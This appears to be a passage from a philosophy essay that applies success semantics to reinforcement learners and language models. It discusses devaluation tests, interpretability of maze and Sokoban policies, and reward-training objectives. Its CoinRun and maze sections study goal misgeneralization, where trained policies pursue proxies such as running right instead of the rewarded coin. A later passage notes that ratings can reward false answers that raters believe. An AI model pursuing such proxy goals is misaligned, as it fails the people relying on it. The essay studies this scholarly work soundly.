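Successor features predict what will happen if the learner keeps to its policy. That policy depends on what the learner used to want, so successor features are not quite beliefs that can serve any desire. Suppose there are also two bowls of water next to the food on the left, and only one bowl on the right. A learner that has always gone for the food and ignored the water beside it still has ψ = (1, 0) for left. When the food loses its value, the learner goes right for one bowl of water, although going left would have given it two.

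Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing the successor features of several policies. If the learner had once practised looking for water, it would also have ψ = (0, 2) for left under that policy, giving left a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The learner takes whichever action has the highest value under any of its stored policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as following any one of those policies, provided the predictions are accurate. But the learner can still miss an opportunity that none of its stored policies would have taken.

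Successor features also adapt slowly when a route changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test for people that separates changes in reward from changes in route. You first learn that picture A leads to B and then C, which pays $10, while D leads to E and then F, which pays $1. You then see only the later parts of each sequence, with one change. In one version, C pays $1 and F pays $10. In the other, the payments stay the same, but B leads to F and E leads to C. In both versions, you should now prefer D to A.

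A learner with successor features gets the first version right, because it remembers that A leads to C and has learned that C is worth less. In the second version it still expects A to lead to C, and chooses wrongly. A model-based learner gets both right, because it stores each step separately and can recombine them. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* discusses work by Momennejad and colleagues showing that people also have difficulty when the route changes, which suggests that people sometimes rely on such stored predictions too.

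In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that human wants and expectations can't be completely separate. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options.

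For a learner with successor features, the corresponding choice is which features to include. If the only features are meat and dairy, no setting of w can make the learner prefer spicy food. This limit doesn't threaten success semantics, because the theory needs beliefs that can serve many desires, even if past desires influenced which beliefs a person forms. Masha's old values may explain why she thinks in terms of meat and dairy, but her belief that a café serves only dairy can still combine with new desires, such as wanting to take a vegetarian friend to lunch.

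### Devaluation in rats and people

Rats can pass a test much like the one at the fork. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers that led to two different rewards. The researchers then gave them as much of one reward as they wanted before giving them both levers again. For the first five minutes neither lever delivered anything, so the rats couldn't learn from new rewards. They still pressed less on the lever for the reward they had just been given, whether or not they had received cocaine earlier in the study.

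The psychologist Adams found that rats adjusted to devaluation after moderate training but not after much longer training, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that later studies repeated this result. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had alcohol beforehand, although individual rats varied.

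The evidence that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation is weak. Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for M&M's or Fritos, some for one day and others for three, and then let them eat their fill of one snack. The group with more training was more likely to keep working for that snack. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits, including attempts to repeat this study. *The evaluation of devaluation* replaced the food with money and also found no effect of longer training. It suggests that apparent habits in this kind of experiment often mean the devaluation didn't work. Experimenters can't force people to eat until they are full, and people may be embarrassed to overeat, so someone who keeps pressing for a snack may still want it.

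So we can use the test to find out whether an action depends on a desire only if we already know whether the desire has gone. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may be acting from habit, or it may still be hungry. This is another reason to want an independent account of desire.

Habits and flexible choices can exist in the same animal. Russek and colleagues describe experiments in which damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, stopped it adjusting to devaluation. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part still adjusted, even after very long training. This fits the idea that brains contain both model-free and model-based learning, though Collins and Cockburn warn in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that dividing learning into two systems can distort the questions researchers ask. Success semantics needs only some behaviour that depends on separate expectations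 and desires, which most rats and people seem to have, whether or not that behaviour comes from a separate learning system.

### Acting for reasons

Some programs search ahead before they act. At the fork, such a program would use its model to predict that left leads to food and right to water, evaluate both outcomes and take the better action. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such programs can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

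The devaluation test helps show why searching ahead might matter. The program's prediction that left leads to food is a reason to go left if it wants food, and a reason not to if the food is poisonous. A person's belief about where the food is can likewise be a reason for either action. The model-free learner went left because there was food there in the past, but it has no current state about food that could count for or against any action.

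*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends the view that model-free learners have a fast, habitual kind of intentionality. After all, we say that people intend to do things they do out of habit. But people also have other ways of deciding, and they can usually stop a habit when it no longer gets them what they want. The paper notes that several processes may inform any human action, whereas a typical reinforcement learner only looks up an action in its policy. This difference matters for success semantics because the looked-up action doesn't depend on a separate belief.

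Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, also argue that reinforcement learners have representations. They are replying to radical enactivists, philosophers who think skills such as catching a leaf in the wind involve no representations. Rusanen and colleagues accept that a learner's internal states needn't be snapshots of its surroundings. In their view, the learner's value estimates represent goals in terms of expected outcomes, and its model represents what would happen next if the learner took a given action. They hold that we should judge such states by how much reward they help the learner get, rather than by whether they depict the world correctly.

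This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because on success semantics a state represents the world correctly if actions based on it succeed. Judging a belief by the success of the actions it could lead to is therefore a way of judging whether it is true.

Success semantics also conflicts with Rusanen and colleagues' view of what the model represents. They say it represents the formal environment that the designers specify for the algorithm, not the real leaf or hand. That may be right for a program that only runs in a simulation. But if a robot uses the model to catch real leaves, it succeeds only when there is a real leaf where it reaches. Rusanen and colleagues agree that real tasks often require the formal environment to correspond well enough to the physical one. When success depends on that correspondence, there is good reason to say the model is about the real leaf.

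### Models that only have to be useful

People often call a learned model of this kind a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term now covers many kinds of system, and that a world model only needs to capture the properties of the environment that matter for its purpose. One line of research measures a model's accuracy solely by its usefulness.

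Most methods for learning a model try to predict the next situation as accurately as possible. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a learner with limited resources does better to learn only what helps it to estimate values. A model-based learner improves its estimate for a situation s by calculating

Σ_a π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

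The Bellman update adds the average reward for the next step to the discounted average of v, the estimated value of the situation the learner reaches. A model supplies r, the expected reward, and p, the probability of each next situation. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation always gives the same result with both.

Suppose a door leads to a red room half the time and a blue room half the time, and both rooms have a value of 5. The average value is then 5. A model that always predicts the red room also gives 5, so it is value equivalent to the real environment, even though it is wrong about the colour half the time.

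This is the closest match in engineering to success semantics. If none of the learner's actions would fail because the room was blue, then on success semantics the learner's state isn't about the colour, and we shouldn't call it false when the room is blue. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says that such models can ignore aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

A model has to be more accurate if the learner uses it for more purposes. Suppose it must also work with a second value function, on which the red room is worth 10 and the blue room nothing. The correct average is still 5, but the model that always predicts red gives 10. A model that has to work with every possible value function must get every probability right, because if one room is worth 1 and everything else 0, the average is the probability of reaching that room. Papineau said much the same about the kimu, whose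 state would simply represent red if they used it for enough different ends.

Grimm says the principle helps to explain the success of programs such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. MuZero searches ahead using a model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not the next board or screen.

However, a model like this can lose the separation that made searching ahead promising. If training requires only that it predict a reward of 1 for going left, it needn't have any state for food. It could then look several steps ahead and still go left after the food had lost its value, because it would wrongly predict the same reward. A model trained only for food also wouldn't need to keep track of water. The learner's predictions are useful for the one thing it was trained for, so they needn't be beliefs that could serve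 other desires.

This problem comes from training for a single fixed reward. A learner with many goals, like the one that has to tell the red room from the blue one, has more use for predictions that don't depend on what it currently wants.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues use an agent's choices between goals to work out how its environment behaves. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent can aim for the gate to open either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals.

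When r is 6, the gate has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent chooses that goal. When r is 7, the gate has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent switches to that goal. We can infer from the switch at 7 that the gate opens roughly 70% of the time.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to be good at enough goals must learn a world model. They mean that we can reconstruct the probabilities from its policy. They say their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows about its environment.

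This limitation matters a great deal for success semantics, which needs a single state, like a person's belief, that guides many choices. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent has one. The method estimates one probability using only the agent's first choice for each of n pairs of goals. An agent could make those choices from a long list of goals with the right first move beside each. We could reconstruct the probability from the list, but no single state would guide all the choices. If the gate became stiffer and someone corrected one entry, the others would stay the same, whereas a person who learned that the gate had become stiffer would change their mind about all of them.

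A network that does well at a huge number of goals probably still has shared states, since a separate entry for each goal would take up too much space. But researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it has them.

Real agents also fail at many goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any imperfect agent that chooses by looking only at its goal and current situation will do far worse than it could at some long goal. They therefore check the probability of one consequence of one action at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that probability. For an agent that performs perfectly on a set of goals with up to 51 steps, their method gives an error of at most 1/(2 × 52), or about 0.01, compared with up to 0.1 on the original bound. The method requires the true probability in advance, so it can confirm that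 an agent has the probability right but can't discover it.

Lu and colleagues point out that an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about things that don't affect its success. Success semantics is compatible with this up to a point. But if nothing the agent would ever do depends on some part of its model, the theory gives no grounds for saying that the part represents anything, even falsely.

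What an agent must know also depends on what its goals are about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* considers agents that can't fully observe their situation. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, like Prema with the cherries in her handbag. If its goals concern what is really there, it needs to know the real probabilities to choose well between those goals, but if they concern only what it observes, it can be a perfect agent without knowing how the underlying world works. So two agents with the same observations and actions may need different knowledge if one wants food and the other wants only the appearance of food.

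## Where trained policies resist the desire-first account

An effect that brings reward in training usually occurs alongside others that don't. The corridor program, for example, could reach the food only by reaching the end of the corridor. If someone later moves the food, the program may still head for the end. A defender of the selected-effect account then has to decide whether the program wanted the food and made a mistake, or wanted something else all along. The account also assumes that some state of the policy functions as a desire and that training favoured this state for a single effect, but trained policies may not meet either assumption.

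### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

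*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment. Its network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The network kept moving right after passing a coin, so it probably picked up most coins only because they lay in its way.

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*, a distinction that seems to fit this case. He describes a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size, not its colour, determines whether it gets through.

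In CoinRun, touching the coin caused the reward, while standing next to the wall only accompanied it. Training selected policies that ended up at the wall, but it selected them for touching the coin. So the selected-effect account seems to imply that the policy wants the coin.

However, moving right, unlike standing next to the wall, helped to bring about the reward, because it took the character to the coin. Training therefore selected for moving right as well, and moving right comes earlier in the series of effects. Thirst counted as a desire for water because taking in water was the first useful effect that many different movements shared. In CoinRun, running, climbing and jumping over enemies all helped by taking the character further right, so the same rule suggests that the policy wants to move right.

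This fits the policy's behaviour and another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They rewarded a network for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Picking up keys was a step towards reward, much as sex was a step towards having children, and in both cases the desire seems to be for the earlier step.

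Whyte's account suggests that the policy wants the coin instead. If training resumed, a coin found halfway would strengthen the behaviour that led to it, and reaching the end without a coin would not. But this may show what further training would teach the policy to want, rather than what it wants now.

### False belief or different desire

Suppose the coin lies halfway along a level and the policy runs past it to the end. We could say that the policy wants the coin and falsely believes the coin is at the end. Or we could say that it wants to get to the end, correctly believes that the end is to the right, and gets what it wants, although it earns no reward. Both descriptions fit the principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires, as both readings did for the animal at the fork.

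The policy runs past a coin in plain view, which is the obvious evidence against the idea that it wants the coin but has a false belief about where it is. A person who wanted the coin would correct that belief as soon as they saw it. The coin also made no discernible difference to the network's value estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin, and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere.

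They also made the end wall permeable. A policy that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there, and one that expected a coin there should have stopped or looked around. The policy instead ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. This is good evidence that it wasn't trying to reach the wall, but it may still have wanted the coin and believed that the coin was always further to the right. We can keep attributing that desire and adjust the belief to fit whatever the policy does, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

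A devaluation test would be more informative. Researchers could train the same network in a small room where it loses points for touching a coin, until it learns to avoid coins. If it had been running to the end of each level to get a coin, it should now stop running there. If it had wanted to move right, it should run as before. If the extra training disturbed the rest of the network, the result would be hard to interpret, but the two descriptions at least predict different behaviour.

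Another approach is to look inside the network for the belief. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to navigate a grid to a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been good if this map had been accurate, which suggests that many of its failures came from a poor grasp of the grid rather than from pursuing something else.

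This evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some agreement would arise by chance. The model's moves also did not change when the researchers altered the activity, one layer at a time, at the positions they had used to reconstruct the map. And the researchers knew the goal because they had stated it in the model's instructions, whereas in CoinRun the goal is what we are trying to find out. Still, if no state in the CoinRun network represents the coin as being at the end of the level when it is visible halfway, there is little reason to attribute the false belief to the network.

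Papineau's general schema does attribute to the policy something like a belief that the coin is on the right. On this schema, the state that makes the policy run right represents the condition that ensures running right leads to touching the coin. That condition is that the coin is on the right, so the state is false in most test levels. The policy is a real example of Pietroski's imaginary kimu, whose attraction to red represented safety. But the coin's position, like the game's physics, was the same in every training level, and some of Millikan's interpreters exclude such constant conditions from content. If they are right, the state was never about the coin's position, and the policy fails without a false belief, as when someone goes to a cupboard for food and finds it locked.

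The best reply is that training with so little variety leaves the policy's desire unsettled, and that more variety settles it. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy did much better on the test levels if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In such levels moving right no longer reliably brings the reward, and the first useful effect shared by the successful movements is reaching the coin, so the selected-effect account matches the behaviour. The account can also reasonably leave a desire unsettled if the desire's history does, as it may for the woman who visits the park for the flowers and the rest.

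But a policy's behaviour sometimes favours one goal when its training history fits several. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The rewarded object had been both yellow and a line, so selection for reaching it gives no reason to prefer one feature. The network presumably followed colour because colour was easier for it to learn. If the policy wants yellow things, something other than its selected effects must help to explain why. Neander's theory could appeal to the features the network responds to, but Papineau wanted to explain content without them.

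### Looking for the desire inside a maze policy

We can say that a policy desires the coin and has a false belief about its position only if the policy has two states that could vary separately. A network that turns pixels into moves may not have two such states. Researchers have looked inside several trained policies for states that represent their goals.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from the same research as the CoinRun policy. It controlled a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze in training, but could be anywhere in tests. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese diverged from the route to the top right corner. In others it ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. It was more likely to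 go for cheese that was close, both in steps and in a straight line.

About halfway through the network, activity forms 128 grids, called channels, which correspond to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether this affected the mouse's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move where the routes part changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Raising a single value in one channel, out of 32,768 across all 128, was often enough to send the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its location.

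Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they are more like beliefs about where the cheese is, because their activity follows the cheese around the maze, as the detective's list follows the basket. One experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers measured how the cheese changed the network's activity and then subtracted that change. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse then behaved as if there were no cheese. Losing either a desire for cheese or a belief about where it was could explain this behavior. But the same subtraction worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. This fits the loss of a belief better, since losing a belief that there is cheese in a certain place should affect only that place, whereas losing a desire for cheese should make the mouse ignore it anywhere.

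Training probably selected these channels for their effect, because going where they were active led the mouse to the cheese, which brought reward. On Papineau's schema, activity at a spot therefore represents cheese there, and researchers who raise the activity at an empty spot create a false representation. However, Mini and colleagues examined only the finished network, so the history of selection is an inference from how the network was trained and what the channels now do.

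Mini and colleagues also found something that might be a desire for the corner. They opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze, measured how this changed the network's activity, and added the change to its activity in the original maze. The mouse became more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that adding the change raises the priority of going there. It might instead make the network register a path to the corner, which would again be more like a belief. If the change carried the desire, we would expect subtracting it to make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, but it did not.

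### Plans without a separate goal

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a network that plays Sokoban well forms plans, although its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead.

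Simple classifiers called linear probes were trained on the network's internal activity at each square. One kind predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted from which direction the player would next step onto it, if at all. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate if the network had extra time before its first move.

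Bush and colleagues then changed the routes to see whether the network would follow them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Along the short route they added the pattern of activity that meant the player or box would never go that way, and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction of that route. Depending on which layer they changed, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, and the box took it in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of similar strength, the long route was taken in only 4% to 34% of levels.

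Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar network more closely. They could read its planned routes from 59 of its 96 channels without probes. At each step they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, and the proportion of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

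These routes are directive because they make the network push boxes in certain directions, but they are closer to intentions than to desires. A planned route changes from level to level, while the goal of getting boxes onto targets stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues trace this goal to fixed connections, which start routes at the boxes and the targets and extend them until they meet. If anything in the network functions as a desire, it is these connections. Unlike thirst, they don't come and go, and nothing the network learns about a level can change the goal.

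The evidence that training selected these states is better than for the maze policy. Bush and colleagues compared versions of their network from the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its activity predicted future moves well. This is a correlation, but together with the effect of erasing the routes, it makes it likely that training preserved these states because they helped to solve levels.

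The network's preference for short routes shows how a policy can have a selected effect that no state represents. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in Sokoban, so training favoured short solutions. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that when the network chooses between routes, activity is no weaker for long routes than for short ones. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network's separate estimate of future reward probably does depend on route length, but the network doesn't seem to use that estimate to choose a route. A person who prefers short walks may turn one down because they know it is longer, but the network does not reject a route because it represents that route as longer.

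A defender can reply that a state may have content even in a creature without desires, as the frog's visual signal does on Papineau's later view. The later layers of the maze network could have the function of getting the mouse to the cheese, and that function would determine what the 11 channels represent, even though no separate state represents the goal.

The reply is convincing for belief-like states, but it doesn't explain what the policy desires. It also ties the content of each state to one use. Abel and Ho describe goals as states that combine with new knowledge. If you want to avoid injury and learn that stretching helps, you start to stretch. If we can't find a state in the maze network that would combine with new information this way, we can say what the network's behaviour is for, but we have no reason to say that it wants cheese in the sense success semantics requires.

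### One policy, several rewards

Designers often change the reward during training, or train a network on one task and then another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects systematically. They trained 12 networks to find an object in a maze, each with a different combination of colour and shape, such as a red cross or a blue ring. They then trained copies of these networks to find a second object, which produced 96 more networks. They put each network in mazes with two objects, covering 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

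The networks had never had to choose between two goals, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each network. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the experiment with the yellow gem.

Attachments from the first stage persisted through the second, even when the second goal lacked the relevant feature. If both goals shared a feature, the network became more attached to it and less attached to whatever was new about the second goal. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until their sum reaches a target.

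In a simplified version of the model, all features are equally easy to learn, and the two features of an object share any shortfall equally. Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and a network trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses:

| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After training on black crosses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

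When the second stage begins, a black cross already has a value of 0.5 because of its shape. The shortfall is 0.5, so black and cross each gain 0.25. At the end, a red cross is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and a black cross is worth 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The network therefore prefers the red cross, which no longer brings reward. If the stages came in the opposite order, it would prefer black crosses.

Brown and Young's full model predicted the networks' choices better than a model based only on the last stage of training. But a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of what the networks prefer. Brown and Young also trained each network only once, so the results for individual networks are less certain than the general pattern.

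It is unclear what such a network wants after the second stage. If only its most recent training counts, it wants black crosses, and its attraction to red has no function even though it still makes the network choose red objects. If all its training counts equally, we need some way to combine two stages that rewarded different things.

The best reply is to consider each component's history separately, as biologists do with organs. The second stage had no red goals, so the attraction to red last brought reward in the first stage, when it helped the network reach red crosses. It was therefore most recently selected for that effect. The attraction to crosses brought reward in both stages, and the effect common to both was reaching a cross. The network would then have more than one desire, each with its own history. But this reply depends on finding separate components for red and for crosses.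 Brown and Young's values belong to a model that predicts what the networks choose, and Brown and Young didn't look for corresponding states inside the networks.

Components would matter even more if the stages conflicted. Suppose designers first reward a network for reaching red crosses and then punish it for reaching them. The second stage might reverse the old attraction, which would then lose its function, as wings did when penguins' ancestors stopped flying. Or it might leave the attraction in place and add something that overrides it. Both networks would avoid red crosses for now, but only the second would still have a state that training had once selected for reaching them. (Language models go through several stages of training, not all of which use reward.)

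A single training stage can also have more than one objective. The CoinRun network produced both moves and value estimates from the same early layers. Training adjusted these layers both to bring more reward and to make the estimates more accurate, so a state in them might exist partly because it helped to predict reward. The two objectives had different results. The value estimates were highest just before the permeable wall, but the character ran straight through it.

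Papineau could set aside the function of predicting reward, just as he set aside the way a soldier's false belief boosts his courage. But predicting reward, unlike boosting courage, gives a state a rival truth condition, because a prediction is accurate or inaccurate whatever anyone wants. Designers include value estimates only to help the policy earn more reward, but the training algorithm adjusts the layers to improve the estimates whether or not this brings more reward. A state trained this way could have descriptive content that doesn't depend on any desire, which the desire-first account has no obvious way to explain.

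Other objectives are less troublesome. Langosco and colleagues also gave the network a small bonus for making its choices less predictable, a common way to keep a learner trying new actions. Training therefore selected for some randomness, but it would be odd to say that the policy wants to be unpredictable. Butlin's account of goals explains why. The algorithm calculates the bonus from the probabilities of the actions, not from their outcomes. The network therefore doesn't learn to be unpredictable for the sake of any later outcome, so unpredictability isn't one of its goals.

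## Language models trained by reward

A maze network starts with random weights and learns everything it represents while being trained by reward, but a language model acquires most of its knowledge before it receives any reward. Engineers first train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and only later reward it for the results of what it writes. If beliefs get their content from the desires they serve, it is unclear what the model's states could be about during pretraining, when it has no desires for them to serve.

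### States formed by predicting text

In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.) The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model could represent anything beyond patterns in language. They discuss Bender and Koller's story about an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering them itself. It has never come across a coconut, so the word "coconut" in its messages seems to mean something only to the people who receive them.

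Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can represent things in the world. On their view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning favoured the state because it does. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about that world. A model gets this information second hand, but so do most of us when we learn about quarks and ancient cities.

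For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training after pretraining, in which people rate answers for accuracy, among other things. States that help the model give accurate answers persist because they carry information about the facts, so they acquire the function of tracking the facts.

This argument resembles success semantics, with accurate answers in place of satisfied desires. But an accurate answer is a true sentence, and the sentence has a meaning because people gave it one. So the argument could explain how a model's states come to have content, but not how anything came to have content in the first place. A reward for working programs avoids this limitation. Suppose a state leads a model to leave out a check for missing dates, and the program then works only if no dates are missing. We can say that the state represents that no dates are missing, without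 interpreting any sentence.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that this later training directs a model's states towards human beliefs rather than the world. If most raters wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" would earn the reward. A frog gains nothing from swallowing a speck of dirt, but a false answer that raters believe earns a model as much reward as a true one. The objection is strong against rewards based on human ratings. It is weaker when the reward depends on running the model's code to see whether it works, because people's expectations can't make faulty code run correctly.

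Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough by itself. There are many more ways to describe situations than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sequences of words. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. Its internal activity came to encode which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers changed one square in this internal record from the opponent's to the player's, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

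This is better evidence than a mere resemblance between a model's states and the world. For example, GPT-3, when given some colour words with their numerical codes, did well at producing codes for other colour words, which suggests that its states for colours are arranged much as the colours are. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a correspondence isn't sufficient for content, though it treats content about the world as a real possibility for models trained only on text. In Othello-GPT, the states also affect the predictions. But Othello, unlike most text, has fixed rules, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to have this result only in limited domains.

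One might doubt that pretraining is a form of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls it artificial selection but notes that its changes, unlike mutations, aren't random. The best answer for reinforcement learners doesn't work for pretraining, because a model in pretraining doesn't try anything out. A defender has to rely instead on Arthur's comparison with selective breeding, or on the view that any learning from feedback can create functions.

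If pretraining does create functions, the desire-first account has a problem. Othello-GPT's internal state would represent the board because tracking the board led to correct predictions, and no desire would be involved. The CoinRun network's value estimates raised the same problem, but in a language model it extends to most of what the model has learned. A defender could deny that these states have any content until the model uses them to get reward. Othello-GPT would then have no states about the board until someone rewarded it for winning, even though its record of the board already guided its predictions.

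Papineau's general schema provides a better reply, because it requires an end but not a desire. If the end is a correct prediction, the state represents the condition that ensures the prediction is correct, namely that the board is a certain way. Content is still connected to success, but success no longer means satisfying a desire.

### Rewarding whole answers

Reward training usually starts from the pretrained model, often after some further training on sample answers. Engineers don't want the model to lose what it has learned, so they maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the earlier model:

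E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the reward, π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the earlier model. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the answers π gives. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from π_ref.

Suppose the earlier model gave the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one wrong answer the rest of the time. A policy that is right 80% of the time gains 0.6 in expected reward. Its divergence from the earlier model is 0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4, or about 0.83. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a β of 0.04 to train a model to solve mathematical problems. At that setting the penalty is about 0.03, far less than the gain. If β were 1, the penalty would be about 0.83 and would outweigh the gain.

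The best policy under this objective multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by e^{r/β} and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had before. If the earlier model gave a correct proof by algebra nine times as often as a correct proof by geometry, the best policy still does. Reward explains why the model gives correct proofs, but its preference for algebra is explained only by its earlier training. On the selected-effect account, that preference has no function that comes from reward.

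The penalty itself doesn't give the model a goal of resembling its earlier self, just as the bonus in CoinRun didn't give the network a goal of being unpredictable.

Many systems train a value function alongside the policy, often a second network of similar size. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a method that doesn't need one, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each of them. The weight of answer i in the update is

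A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If four answers receive 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the weights are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token of the first and last answers more likely, and every token of the other two less likely. (The algorithm also limits how far one update can go.)

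| Rewards in the group | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none given |

A right answer gets more weight when the other answers in its group are wrong, so the answers compete, as Garson and Papineau require for selection without reproduction. The competition stops once every answer in the group is right. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the answers' weights are then all zero and only the penalty can still change the model. So reward establishes a habit of answering correctly but does nothing to maintain it once the model stops making mistakes.

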